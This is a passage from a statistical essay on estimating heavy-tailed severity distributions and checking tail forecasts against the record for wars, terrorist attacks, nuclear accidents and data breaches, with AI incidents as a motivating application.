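Kinds of incident matter for the severity tail when some have heavier tails than others. Suppose one kind has a tail exponent of 2 and another has 0.8. Each tenfold increase in size makes incidents of the first kind 100 times rarer but incidents of the second only about six times rarer. Even if the second kind is uncommon, it accounts for nearly all incidents above a large enough size. In general, the kind with the smallest tail exponent determines the far tail of a mixture. *On Tail Decay Rate Estimation of Loss Function Distributions* (Haxholli and Lorenzi, 2023) proves that this also holds, under some conditions, for mixtures of a continuous range of distributions.

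How far out this happens depends on how rare the heavier-tailed kind is. Measure severity in units of the threshold, so that every incident has a size of at least 1, and let 99.9% of incidents be of a common kind with tail exponent 2 and 0.1% of a rare kind with tail exponent 0.8. Then

P(size ≥ x) = 0.999 · x^(−2) + 0.001 · x^(−0.8).

The two terms are equal when x^1.2 = 999, which gives x ≈ 316. Above that size, most incidents are of the rare kind. The table gives the expected number of each kind per million incidents and compares their total with a forecast that uses the common kind's exponent of 2 for all incidents.

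| Severity of at least | Common kind, per million | Rare kind, per million | Total relative to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,990 | 158 | 1.01 times |
| 100 | 100 | 25 | 1.25 times |
| 316 | 10 | 10 | 2 times |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4 | 5 times |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 64 times |

A record of 1,500 incidents would almost certainly not show this. On average, it would contain 1.5 incidents of the rare kind, with a 22% chance of none, and 0.03 incidents of size 316 or more, counting both kinds. The largest incident would typically have a size of about 40, and at that size most incidents are still of the common kind. A power law fitted to the whole record would have a tail exponent very close to 2, with a margin of error of about 0.05, so it would describe the common kind. The fit would also imply a mean severity of 2 units. The true mean is infinite, because a single kind with a tail exponent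 below 1 makes the mean of the whole mixture infinite.

A longer record does not always solve the problem. Panov and Morozova (2021), in *Extreme value analysis for mixture models with heavy-tailed impurity*, study a mixture of a common kind of incident, whose tail is lighter than any power law, and a rare kind that follows a power law. If the rare kind's share stays fixed as the record grows, the power law eventually determines the largest incident. But if the share shrinks so that the expected number of rare incidents either stays bounded or grows without limit but slowly enough, the largest incident has the same limiting distribution as if the rare kind did not exist. A growing record can therefore be uninformative about a rare kind if nearly all the added incidents are of the common kind.

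Terrorism provides a real but uncertain example. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* fits power laws to the deaths and injuries from attacks between 1968 and 2006, for all attacks together and for each type of weapon. Chemical and biological attacks made up 19 of the 10,878 events, or 0.2%, and had a tail exponent of about 0.5. The exponent was 1.52 for explosives, the most common weapon, and 1.48 for all attacks together, so the overall fit barely reflects the heavier tail of chemical and biological attacks.

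If both fitted lines are extended, chemical and biological attacks would outnumber bombings above roughly 6,700 casualties, while the worst attack in the data had 5,213. But the smaller exponent is based on only 19 events and has a standard error of 0.2. Changing it by that amount moves the crossing point to about 1,600 or 58,000 casualties. The data also overstate the casualties of the largest chemical attack, the Tokyo sarin gas attack, which makes the tail for chemical and biological attacks look heavier than it was.

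Haxholli and Lorenzi recommend estimating the tail of each component separately and taking the heaviest. They developed this method for the errors of machine-learning models, where researchers can generate as many errors from each model as they need. They also warn that taking the largest of many noisy estimates exaggerates how heavy the tail is. For AI incidents, the choice of taxonomy makes the method harder to apply. Broad categories can hide a heavy-tailed kind of incident among milder ones, as the overall fit did for chemical weapons, while narrow categories contain too few incidents to estimate an exponent. In the invented record, half of the 40 kinds have only one incident, which is too few to estimate how heavy the tail is.

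## Estimating an exponent and computing a probability from it

An estimate needs more incidents the further the forecast extends beyond the sizes already observed. A hundred incidents may be enough to estimate how much rarer incidents become when they are ten times larger, but not when they are a million times larger.

*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) sets out a widely used procedure for fitting a power law. The analyst estimates the exponent and the threshold, tests whether a power law could plausibly have produced the data, and compares the power law with other distributions.

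### The exponent and its margin of error

Suppose for now that the analyst knows the threshold. The method of maximum likelihood picks the α that makes the recorded sizes most probable. With its constant written out, the density is

p(x) = (α − 1)/x_min · (x/x_min)^(−α).

For n independent incidents, the probability of the whole record is the product of their densities. Its logarithm is

n·ln(α − 1) − n·ln x_min − α·Σ ln(x_i/x_min),

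where the sum runs over all n incidents. The maximum lies where the derivative with respect to α is zero, so n/(α − 1) = Σ ln(x_i/x_min), and

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i/x_min).

The tail exponent is one divided by the average natural logarithm of the ratio of incident size to the threshold. Suppose five incidents cost $12,000, $15,000, $20,000, $40,000 and $200,000, and the threshold is $10,000. The ratios are 1.2, 1.5, 2, 4 and 20, and their logarithms add up to 5.66. The tail exponent is therefore 5/5.66 = 0.88, and α is one more than that, or 1.88.

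The margin of error depends on how sharply the likelihood peaks. The second derivative is −n/(α − 1)², which gives a standard error of

(α − 1)/√n.

For the five incidents, the standard error of α is 0.39, which gives a 95% range of about 1.1 to 2.7. An incident ten times larger could therefore be anywhere from 1.3 to 50 times rarer. The formula also overestimates α in small samples, which makes large incidents look too rare. If the true α is 2, the average estimate is 2.25 from five incidents and 2.02 from 50. Clauset and colleagues suggest using at least 50 observations as a rule of thumb.

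Death counts are whole numbers, which need a slightly different formula. Replacing x_min with x_min − ½ in the formula above is accurate to about 1% if the threshold is at least 6. At lower thresholds, treating counts as continuous can give an exponent that is far off. When Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 whole numbers from a power law with α = 2.5 and a threshold of 1, the continuous formula gave an estimate of 4.46. An analyst using that figure would conclude that events ten times larger were 2,900 times rarer, when they are only 32 times rarer. This mistake is easy to make with incident records in which most fatal incidents kill one or two people.

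### Why a straight-line fit misleads

An older method is to draw a histogram on logarithmic axes and fit a straight line by least squares, which minimises the squared vertical distances between the line and the points. Clauset and colleagues tested this on 10,000 values from a continuous power law with α = 2.5. Equal-width bins gave an estimate of 1.39, and bins of steadily growing width gave 1.19. Bins in the far tail hold few events, so their heights are mostly noise, and taking logarithms distorts that noise. Least squares still gives a bin with one event as much weight as a bin with thousands.

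Fitting a line to the share of events of at least each size works better, and gave about 2.48 or 2.49 for the same data. But the regression's standard error was as low as 0.0003 when the estimate was off by 0.013, more than 40 times as much. The standard error was too small because the usual formula assumes that the points are independent. Each point counts every event of at least its size, so neighbouring points share most of their events.

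A close fit to the line is also weak evidence of a power law, since a log-normal can look just as straight. Corral and colleagues simulated systems with an exact power law in either the rank-size plot or the distribution of sizes. Fitting the ranks proved inadequate in both cases, while fitting the sizes recovered the exponent, though perhaps with some bias.

The choice of method has changed published estimates. Earlier researchers reported an exponent of 2.44 for the number of partners each protein in yeast interacts with, but Clauset and colleagues found 3.1 ± 0.3 for the same data.

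### Choosing the threshold

In practice the analyst also has to estimate the threshold. For each candidate threshold, the analyst drops all smaller incidents, estimates α from the rest, and compares the actual share of incidents up to each size with the share implied by the fitted power law. The largest gap between these shares is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, and the analyst chooses the threshold with the smallest distance. The gap widens if the threshold is too low, because the smaller incidents do not follow the power law, or too high, because few incidents remain and chance fluctuations are larger.

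Changing the threshold can shift the estimate of α by more than its standard error. Newman's estimate for US family names was 1.94. Clauset and colleagues chose the threshold by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which kept only the 239 most common names, and found 2.5 ± 0.2. With their estimate, names shared by at least ten times as many people are about 32 times rarer, instead of nine. For terrorist attacks, the method put the threshold at 12 deaths and left 547 attacks in the tail, with an uncertainty of 1,663 in that count. In their simulations, the method needed about 1,000 events above the threshold to estimate the threshold well.

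Belzile and Davison (2026) review more than 40 ways of choosing a threshold in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*. A high threshold leaves few events and a wide margin of error, while a low one includes ordinary events that may distort the extrapolation. Belzile and Davison note that analysts often ignore the uncertainty in this choice once they have made it. *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits* (2026) reports that, for networks, automating the choice does not remove bias from the fit.

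### Testing the fit

The formula for α gives a value even when the data don't follow a power law, so the next step is to test whether a power law is plausible. The analyst generates many synthetic records, each with as many incidents as the real one. Sizes above the threshold come from the fitted power law, and sizes below it are drawn at random from the real incidents below the threshold. The analyst then fits each synthetic record from scratch and computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the record and its own fit. The p-value is the share of synthetic records with a larger distance than the real one. Clauset and colleagues rule out the power law if the p-value is 0.1 or less, and recommend about 2,500 synthetic records for a p-value accurate to two decimal places.

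Refitting every synthetic record is essential because a curve fitted to a record lies closer to it than a curve fixed in advance. Standard tables of the distance assume a fixed curve, so they would make the power law look better than it is. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* therefore gives a separate table for power laws, based on 10,000 simulated data sets for each sample size.

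A high p-value is weak evidence for a power law when there are few observations. The test typically failed to rule out a power law when given 100 or fewer observations from a log-normal or exponential distribution.

### Comparison with other distributions

The last step compares the power law with a rival distribution, such as a log-normal fitted to the same incidents above the threshold. The analyst takes the logarithm of each incident's density under the power law, subtracts the logarithm of its density under the rival, and adds up the differences across all incidents. A positive total favours the power law and a negative one favours the rival. A total near zero could have either sign by chance, so the analyst uses a second p-value to judge whether the sign is reliable.

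Another alternative is the power law with a cut-off, whose density is proportional to x^(−α)·e^(−λx). The exponential factor is close to 1 for small sizes but makes events much rarer beyond a size of about 1/λ. A pure power law is the special case λ = 0, so the cut-off version always fits at least as well. The test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce.

Clauset and colleagues applied the whole procedure to 24 data sets that researchers had proposed as power laws. The table gives their results for six hazards.

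| Data set | Events in the tail | α | p-value for the power law | Against the log-normal | Against the cut-off version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in wars, relative to population | 70 | 1.7 ± 0.2 | 0.20 | Undecided | Undecided |
| Deaths in terrorist attacks | 547 | 2.4 ± 0.2 | 0.68 | Undecided | Undecided |
| Customers affected by US blackouts | 59 | 2.3 ± 0.3 | 0.62 | Undecided | Undecided |
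| Intensity of solar flares | 1,711 | 1.79 ± 0.02 | 1.00 | Undecided | Cut-off favoured |
| Area of US wildfires | 521 | 2.2 ± 0.3 | 0.05 | Log-normal favoured | Cut-off favoured |
| Intensity of California earthquakes | 11,697 | 1.64 ± 0.04 | 0.00 | Log-normal favoured | Cut-off favoured |

The cut-off version fits better for the two hazards with the most events in the tail, while the comparison is undecided for the two with the fewest. The undecided results may therefore reflect too little data rather than a true power law. For solar flares, the pure power law gets a perfect score on the first test but still fits worse than the cut-off version, which shows why the comparison is necessary.

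The tests ruled out the power law for seven of the 24 data sets and the log-normal for only one. Clauset and colleagues found the power law truly convincing only for word frequencies. They doubt that any test could distinguish a power law from a log-normal over a realistic range of sizes without an extremely large data set.

### Incidents that come in clusters

Every formula so far assumes that incidents are independent. In *Testing statistical laws in complex systems*, Gerlach and Altmann (2019) generated numbers that follow an exact power law with α = 1.5 in the long run, but in which each number depends on the one before. As the sample grew, the standard test rejected the true power law almost every time. The estimates of α also varied more than they did for independent data, so the usual standard error was too small.

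Their remedy is to find how far apart two observations must be to be effectively independent, then divide the number of observations by that distance. In the artificial data the distance was 407 steps, so 100,000 observations carried about as much information as 245 independent ones. When they shuffled the data, drew random samples of about that size and repeated the test, it rejected the true power law only 5% of the time, as it should.

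The correction changed the result for some real data. When the test treated 59,555 California earthquakes as independent, it rejected the standard law of earthquake magnitudes, but after the correction it did not. For a network of internet connections, the test rejected the power law even after the correction. Failing to reject a law does not prove it, and the correction leaves much less data with which to detect a deviation.

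Suppose 100 AI incidents above the threshold come from only 20 faults, and incidents from the same fault are about the same size. The record then contains about as much information as 20 independent incidents. If α is 2, the standard error of its estimate is 0.22, instead of the 0.10 it would be with 100 independent incidents.

### The generalized Pareto distribution

Statisticians who study floods and storms usually start from a broader family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution. It describes by how much an event exceeds a high threshold u:

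P(excess ≥ x) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ determines the tail. If ξ is positive, the far tail is a power law with tail exponent 1/ξ, so ξ equals the rank exponent, 1/(α − 1). If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential. If ξ is negative, no event can exceed the threshold by more than −σ/ξ.

This family is attractive because of a theorem that, for a wide class of distributions, the excesses over a threshold approach the generalized Pareto form as the threshold rises, whatever the distribution looks like lower down. The analyst can therefore estimate from the data whether the tail is a power law, instead of assuming that it is.

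This flexibility makes the estimate less precise. Belzile and Davison give a standard error for ξ of (1 + ξ)/√n, compared with ξ/√n when the analyst assumes a power law. With ξ = 1 and 100 events, the error doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. The 95% range for ξ is then about 0.6 to 1.4, which corresponds to an α between 1.7 and 2.6.

But assuming a power law can be worse if the assumption is wrong. Belzile and Davison analysed 3,311 summer days with more than 2 millimetres of rain in the Italian city of Padova. As they lowered the threshold, the power-law estimate of the rainfall expected once in 100 years kept rising, while the generalized Pareto estimate stayed almost constant.

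A positive fitted ξ does not prove that the tail is a power law, because the theorem describes a limit and real thresholds may be far from it. Normal and log-normal distributions both have ξ = 0 in the limit, but they approach it very slowly. Over any practical range, fits to normal data give negative values, while fits to log-normal data give positive values, as they would for a power law.

### How common power laws are

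Researchers disagree about how many real data sets follow power laws, partly because they define the term differently. The main dispute concerns networks, where the size of a node is its number of links. In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2018) applied the tests above to 927 network data sets, many of which yield several networks, such as one for each point in time. The strictest standard required an α between 2 and 3 and at least 50 nodes in the tail. The power law also had to pass the first test in at least 90% of a data set's networks and have no better rival in at least 95% of them. Only 4% of the data sets met this standard, and 52% showed at least the weakest evidence of a power law.

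Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, object that nobody should expect a pure power law in noisy data, any more than Newton's laws without friction on Earth. They count any distribution of the form

P(size ≥ x) = ℓ(x)·x^(−(α − 1)),

where ℓ(x) changes so slowly that the ratio ℓ(tx)/ℓ(x) approaches 1 for every fixed t as x grows. A logarithm meets this condition. Under this definition they classed 49% of the undirected networks in a collection of 115 networks as power laws, requiring all of their estimators to agree on an α below 5. They call that cut-off arbitrary. They also explain that no test can settle whether a data set fits the definition, since it concerns only the limit of infinite size.

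The broader definition is of little use to a forecaster, because a distribution can satisfy it and still have any shape between the largest recorded incident and the catastrophe in question. Even a mild correction matters for events that large. If ℓ(x) is 1 + ln(x/x_min), an event a million times the threshold is about 15 times as probable as under the pure power law with the same exponent.

*A classification of natural and social distributions* (Benguigui and Marinov, 2015) surveyed 89 published size distributions from many fields and classed 29% as power laws and 31% as log-normal or similar. It counted a distribution as a power law only if the power law held over the full range of sizes, not just in the tail.

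An article in *Science* stated that the "overwhelming majority" of reported power laws had failed statistical testing. Overcoming Bias' *Rah Power Laws* disputes this using the article's own source, the tests by Clauset and colleagues, which ruled out a power law for only seven of 24 data sets. The *Science* article therefore overstated the failures. But most of the other 17 data sets could equally be log-normal, and a forecast depends on which distribution they follow.

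### From an exponent to a forecast

Suppose that N incidents a year exceed the threshold, and a forecaster wants the chance of at least one incident M times as large as the threshold within T years. A share M^(−(α − 1)) of the incidents above the threshold are that large, so the expected number of them is

λ = N·T·M^(−(α − 1)).

To turn this into a probability, divide the period into k short intervals. If incidents occur independently and at a constant rate, each interval has a chance of about λ/k of containing one of these large incidents. The chance that none of the k intervals does is (1 − λ/k)^k, which approaches e^(−λ) as the intervals become shorter. The chance of at least one is therefore

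1 − exp(−N·T·M^(−(α − 1))).

When λ is small, this probability is almost equal to λ. The return period is 1/(N·M^(−(α − 1))) years. If large incidents come in clusters, the expected number is the same but the chance of at least one is lower.

A hypothetical ten-year record contains 100 incidents that each cost at least $10,000, so N is 10 per year, and the estimate of α is 2. An incident a million times the threshold would cost $10 billion. Over the next ten years, the expected number of incidents at least that large is 10 × 10 × 10^(−6) = 0.0001. The forecast is a one in 10,000 chance of such an incident in that decade, or a return period of 100,000 years.

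With 100 incidents and α = 2, the standard error is 0.1 and the 95% range for α is about 1.8 to 2.2. The chance is one in 630 at 1.8 and one in 160,000 at 2.2, which differ by a factor of 250. In general, this factor is M raised to the width of the range, here 0.4, so it grows as the forecast extrapolates further. For an incident ten times the threshold, it is only 2.5.

More data narrows the range slowly. Reducing the factor from 250 to 10 would take about 550 incidents above the threshold, and reducing it to 2 would take about 6,100. If the 100 incidents come from only 20 independent faults, as in the earlier example, the exponent's 95% range widens to about 1.56–2.44 and the factor rises to about 180,000.

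Using only the best estimate of α also makes the forecast too low. Compared with α = 2, an α of 1.8 raises the chance by 0.15 percentage points, while an α of 2.2 can lower it by at most 0.01. Averaged over a normal distribution for α with a standard error of 0.1, the chance is about 2.6 times as high as at α = 2. This average still assumes that the power law holds.

### A log-normal for the same record

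The choice of distribution can matter far more than the error in α. Suppose the costs in the hypothetical record actually follow a log-normal distribution with a median of $47 and a standard deviation of 2.68 in the natural logarithm of cost. About 2.3% of incidents then cost more than $10,000. Above that threshold, the average logarithm of cost matches that of a power law with α = 2, so the maximum-likelihood formula would give 2, apart from chance error.

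The table gives the chance of at least one incident of each size in ten years, assuming ten incidents a year above the threshold.

| Cost of at least | Power law, α = 1.8 | Power law, α = 2 | Power law, α = 2.2 | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 92% | 63% | 33% | 36% |
| $10 million | 33% | 10% | 2.5% | 1% |
| $10 billion | 1 in 630 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 550 million |

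At $1 million, the log-normal forecast falls within the range of the power-law forecasts. At $10 billion, it is about 1/55,000 of the forecast from the power law with α = 2. The 100 incidents are too few to determine which distribution is right. If the power law were true, it would typically take about 1,000 incidents above the threshold for the likelihood-ratio test to favour it over this log-normal.

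Clauset and colleagues give the same warning about predictions of major earthquakes and meteor impacts, where two curves that fit the data equally well can lead to enormously different conclusions. The blog Three-Toed Sloth (2012) applies it to disaster scenarios based on solar flares. These scenarios depend on a pure power law in the tail, which has only weak support, so they have no real empirical basis. For flares, a power law with a cut-off fits the data better than a pure one.

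The log-normal is not a safe default either. A forecaster who used it would treat a $10 billion incident as practically impossible, based on a record in which the largest incident probably cost about $1 million. One who gave the power law with α = 2 only a 10% chance of being right, and the log-normal 90%, would put the chance of a $10 billion incident at one in 100,000. Almost all of that figure comes from the power law, so it depends mainly on how much weight the forecaster gives each curve. When the data are not enough to choose between curves, Clauset and colleagues recommend considering what mechanism could have produced the sizes.

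### Tails with a ceiling

A pure power law assigns some probability to arbitrarily large harm, even though harm has a maximum. The simplest correction is to cut the distribution off at that maximum. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, object that the probability density then drops abruptly from a substantial value just below the maximum to zero above it, and they propose a smoother method.

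Let Y be the harm from an event, L the smallest harm under study and H the ceiling. The first step is to convert each Y into

Z = L − H·ln((H − Y)/(H − L)).

For events far below the ceiling, Z is nearly the same as Y. If L is negligible, Z is 1.005% of the population for an event that kills 1% of humanity, 69% for one that kills half, and 4.6 times the population for one that kills 99%. Z goes to infinity as Y approaches the ceiling. Because Z has no upper limit, the analyst can fit a generalized Pareto distribution to it and then convert the result back into a distribution for Y. The mean of that distribution is finite even if ξ is above 1. Taleb and Cirillo call it the shadow mean because it is not directly visible in the data.

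Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, applied the method to 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years. They scaled deaths to today's population and set a ceiling of 7.2 billion. For conflicts above 145,000 deaths, they estimated ξ at 1.59 with a standard error of 0.13, which corresponds to an α of about 1.63. The shadow mean was 36.9 million deaths, about twice the recorded average of 17.7 million. The recorded average is lower because the data contain none of the rare events near the ceiling that contribute heavily to the mean.

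*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) estimates a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths for outbreaks with more than 200,000 deaths, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million. This estimate rests on only about 25 outbreaks. The estimated ξ is 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52, so the 95% range, about 0.6 to 2.6, includes values below 1, for which the mean would be finite even without a ceiling on deaths.

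The shadow mean is not very sensitive to the ceiling, H. Raising H from 7.2 to 9 billion increases the shadow mean for conflicts from 36.9 to 40.4 million. With this exponent the mean grows roughly as H^0.37, so a tenfold error in H would change it by a factor of only about 2.4. This is useful for financial harm from AI, where nobody knows the exact ceiling.

The ceiling has little effect on the chance of a catastrophe well below it. Under the fit for conflicts, about one in 440 conflicts above the threshold would kill at least half of humanity. Without the conversion, the same parameters give about one in 360. The deadliest conflict in the data relative to population was China's Three Kingdoms wars, which killed about 19% of the people then alive. Both figures therefore depend on extending the fitted curve from 19% to 50%, a range with no data to check it.

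## How such forecasts have done for wars, terrorism, nuclear accidents and cyberattacks

Researchers have used fitted tails to forecast events larger than any on record for several hazards, and some of these forecasts are now old enough to check. But most forecasts give a catastrophe a low probability, so a decade without one fits a good forecast and a bad one almost equally well. One can often learn more about a forecast's quality from a rival analysis of the same data than from the outcome.

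### Wars and the long peace

In an early analysis of this kind, published in 1948, the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson sorted wars and murders by number of deaths and found that frequency fell as a power of severity. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* puts the density exponent from this and later work on wars at about 2. More recent estimates for battle deaths range from 1.35 to 1.74. A war ten times as deadly is only 2.2 times rarer at the low end of that range and 5.5 times rarer at the high end.

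No war since 1945 has come close to either world war in deaths. If this "long peace" reflects a real change, a power law fitted to two centuries of wars overstates the present danger. Aaron Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, examined 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Above a threshold of 7,061 battle deaths, the fitted exponent α was 1.53 ± 0.07. Long quiet periods after very violent ones were common in Clauset's simulations, even though the frequency of wars and their size distribution never changed. The peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant evidence of a change.

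Clauset's fit implies a war as deadly as the Second World War about once in 200 years. At that rate, the chance of going from 1945 to 2018 without one is 69%. If the danger had halved in 1945, the chance would be 83%. The absence of such a war is therefore only slightly more probable if the danger halved than if it stayed the same, so it takes a long time to tell whether the danger has fallen.

Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, reached a different conclusion from the same collection of wars. They modelled wars of all sizes, rather than just the largest, and looked for a change-point, a date at which the size distribution shifts. The most likely date was 1950, after which wars tended to be less deadly. Including all the wars gives the test more data, but mostly from small and medium wars. The result applies to a future world war only if whatever made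 those wars smaller would also limit the largest ones.

Researchers also disagree about the shape of the far tail. Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky (2004) compared the deadliest tenth of international wars with the full record and concluded that enormous wars are rarer than a single power law implies. They suggested that this is because public pressure for peace grows as a war draws in more people, and because the number of fronts and alliances becomes unmanageable. The deadliest tenth contained only 13 wars, which is too few to settle the question.

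Forecasts that ignore limits on how deadly a war can become soon extend to wars too large to check against any record. In Clauset's model, the median wait for a war with a billion battle deaths is about 1,300 years, with a plausible range of roughly 400 to 11,000. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller's fit in *Only the Dead* gives each new war a 1 in 200 chance of being twice as deadly as the Second World War and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people. If a new war starts every two years, the second figure implies about a 1.2% chance of a war that deadly by 2100. That estimate assumes a war could keep escalating after most of humanity was dead.

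### Attacks on the scale of 11 September

Forecasts for terrorism come with dates, so they can at least be checked against what happened. In February 2005, Dumé reported in *Global terrorism follows a power law* that two students, Aaron Clauset and Maxwell Young, expected another attack at least as severe as that of 11 September 2001 within seven years. Their forecast assumed that the exponent and the frequency of attacks would stay the same.

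No such attack came. The 2025 Global Terrorism Index ranks the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023 as the largest since 2001, according to the Jerusalem Post. Vision of Humanity, the index's website, puts the death toll of that attack at 1,200, compared with 2,749 killed in the 2001 attack on New York.

An event that happens once every seven years on average has a 37% chance of not happening in any given seven-year period, so this miss does not refute the method. But the forecast depended heavily on the details of the fit. For deaths and injuries combined, *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism* (Clauset and Young, 2005) estimated α at 2.17, while *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, with data up to June 2006, estimated it at 2.48. With the later fit and the average frequency of attacks since 1968, an attack with 2,800 casualties would be expected about once every 35 years.

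The frequency of attacks mattered as well. Clauset and Young found that the average time between recorded attacks fell from 28 days in early 1968 to less than 12 hours in 2004. Some of that drop may have come from a change in the database's management in 1998, after which it included many more domestic attacks.

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, estimated the risk more carefully. They first used all the other attacks to estimate how probable an attack as large as the one on New York had been between 1968 and 2007. Their database lists 13,274 deadly attacks in those years, of which 994 killed at least ten people. Above ten deaths, the tail exponent is 1.4. The death toll in New York was 275 times the ten-death threshold, so each of the 994 attacks had a chance of 275^(−1.4), or about 0.00038, of being that large.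 The expected number of attacks that large is 0.38, which makes the chance of at least one 32%.

To allow for uncertainty, Clauset and Woodard repeated the estimate on 10,000 resampled versions of the record, a technique called the bootstrap, and left out the 11 September attack. The power law gave 30% with the threshold fixed at ten deaths. When they re-estimated the threshold each time, it gave 35%, with a 90% range of 18% to 67%. A stretched exponential, whose tail falls faster than a power law but more slowly than an exponential, gave 19%, and a log-normal gave 11%. The data could not distinguish among the three curves. They concluded that the attack was not a statistical outlier.

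Other reasonable choices give higher estimates. The estimate is 53% with the Global Terrorism Database, which defines terrorism more broadly, and 56% with separate fits for each type of weapon.

The method's best result comes from the attacks before 1998, which were mainly international, with attacker and target from different countries. A fit to those attacks alone gave a 48% chance of at least one attack of this size, an estimate an analyst could have made before 2001. The usual alternative at the time, a regression model, did far worse. It used factors such as income and form of government to predict the number of attacks. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* adapted it to predict deaths instead, and it predicted fewer than ten deaths for each attack in the data.

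Clauset and Woodard also made forecasts for 2012–2021 under three scenarios, because they did not know how many attacks there would be.

| Deadly attacks per year | Power law | Stretched exponential | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| 2,000 | 46% | 31% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 82% | 64% |

The decade passed without an attack of this size. Scoring the forecast requires knowing which scenario came closest. START's *Global Terrorism Overview* (2020) counts nearly 17,000 attacks in 2014 and 8,473 in 2019, including those that killed nobody. In the same database, 39% of attacks up to 2007 were deadly. If that share held, there were about 6,600 deadly attacks in 2014 and 3,300 in 2019. The database also contains almost three times as many deadly attacks as the one Clauset and Woodard used, over nearly the same years. Correcting for that gives roughly 2,300 and 1,100, which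 suggests that the middle scenario came closest.

In that scenario, all three curves made a decade without such an attack more likely than not. The power law gave it a 54% chance and the log-normal 81%, so the outcome favours the log-normal by odds of only 1.5 to 1. At the same frequency of attacks, it would take about 74 years without one to raise those odds to 20 to 1. The record since 2012 is therefore too short to show which curve is right.

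The forecast depended more on the number of attacks than on the choice of curve, and that number was hard to foresee. According to the National Academies, attacks worldwide rose from 1,333 in 2002 to 16,903 in 2014, then halved by 2019. A fitted exponent does not capture such changes in frequency. Clauset and Woodard could treat frequency separately because the share of attacks that were severe had been steady. Between 1999 and 2006, the annual number of deadly attacks in their database rose from 180 to 3,555, while the share that killed at least ten people stayed near 8%.

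The severity of attacks can also change. Vision of Humanity's *Key findings from the 2024 Global Terrorism Index* reports that the number of attacks fell by 22% in 2023 while deaths rose by 22%, so the average attack killed 56% more people than the year before. Without the 7 October attack, the increase would still have been about a third. The centre of terrorism had also moved from the Middle East to the central Sahel, where different groups were responsible.

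Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, tested the method on artificial data for which they knew the true chance of a catastrophe. In four of six set-ups, the method's 90% ranges contained the true chance about 90% of the time. In the other two, they did so only 64% and 71% of the time. One of those two used data from a generalized Pareto distribution, for which the method tended to choose too low a threshold and too heavy a tail.

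White (2013), in a comment with the same title, doubts that past rates are a good guide to rare human acts. Nobody had assassinated a US president before 1865, so the record would have implied no assassinations in the next 40 years, but there were three. Extending the rate from those 40 years into the twentieth century would have predicted about five more, but there was only one. White's example covers few events and concerns only their frequency, not their severity, but frequency was also the weakest part of the terrorism forecast.

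### Nuclear accidents and dragon kings

Typical accidents can become less costly while the tail gets heavier, so a record of ordinary accidents can mislead a forecaster about extreme ones. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017) collected the costs of 175 nuclear power incidents and accidents. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the median cost fell to less than a third of its earlier level. But the tail exponent after 1979 was only 0.5 to 0.6, which means that accidents at least ten times as costly were only three to four times rarer.

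The frequency of accidents changed at a different time, after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Accidents costing more than $20 million became much less common, and the rate settled at about 0.003 per reactor per year, or just over one a year worldwide.

Wheatley and colleagues also report that the largest accidents are larger than a power law fitted to the others would predict. Didier Sornette uses the term "dragon kings" for such events, whose size comes from a mechanism that does not operate in smaller ones. In a reactor, for example, an accident may run out of control once the barriers that contain ordinary faults have failed. If dragon kings exist, extrapolating from smaller events underestimates how often catastrophes happen, even when the exponent for those events is correct.

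A wide gap between the largest event and the next is tempting evidence for a dragon king, but power laws produce wide gaps by themselves. Given the size of the second-largest event, the largest is simply a draw from the power law above that size. The chance that it is at least r times as large is therefore

r^(−(α − 1)).

The attack on New York killed 5.5 times as many people as the next-deadliest attack in Clauset and Woodard's data. With a tail exponent of 1.4, the chance of a gap at least that wide is 9%. That is unusual, but it doesn't prove that a separate mechanism was involved. With the exponent of about 0.55 for nuclear accidents, the chance of even a tenfold gap is 28%.

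In the nuclear data, Chernobyl and the 2011 Fukushima disaster together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined. Yet roughly a third of records drawn from a pure power law with this exponent would be at least that lopsided. Two or three extreme events alone can't establish the case for dragon kings, so it has to rest on deviations from the fitted line and on the physics of runaway accidents.

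Wheatley and colleagues forecast a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years, and of one at least as costly as Three Mile Island within 10 to 20 years. These forecasts leave out any safety improvements made in response to Fukushima. At a constant rate, the median wait is 69% of the average, so the first forecast implies an average of 87 to 216 years between accidents at least as costly as Fukushima. The chance of a decade without one is then 89% to 95%, so the next few decades will hardly test the forecast.

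### Stolen records

Two groups studied similar data on cyberattacks and disagreed about both the curve and the trend. Maillart and Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied how many people's personal records each data breach exposed. They found a tail exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1. The exponent was the same for different types of organisation and stayed stable even though losses grew rapidly until mid-2006.

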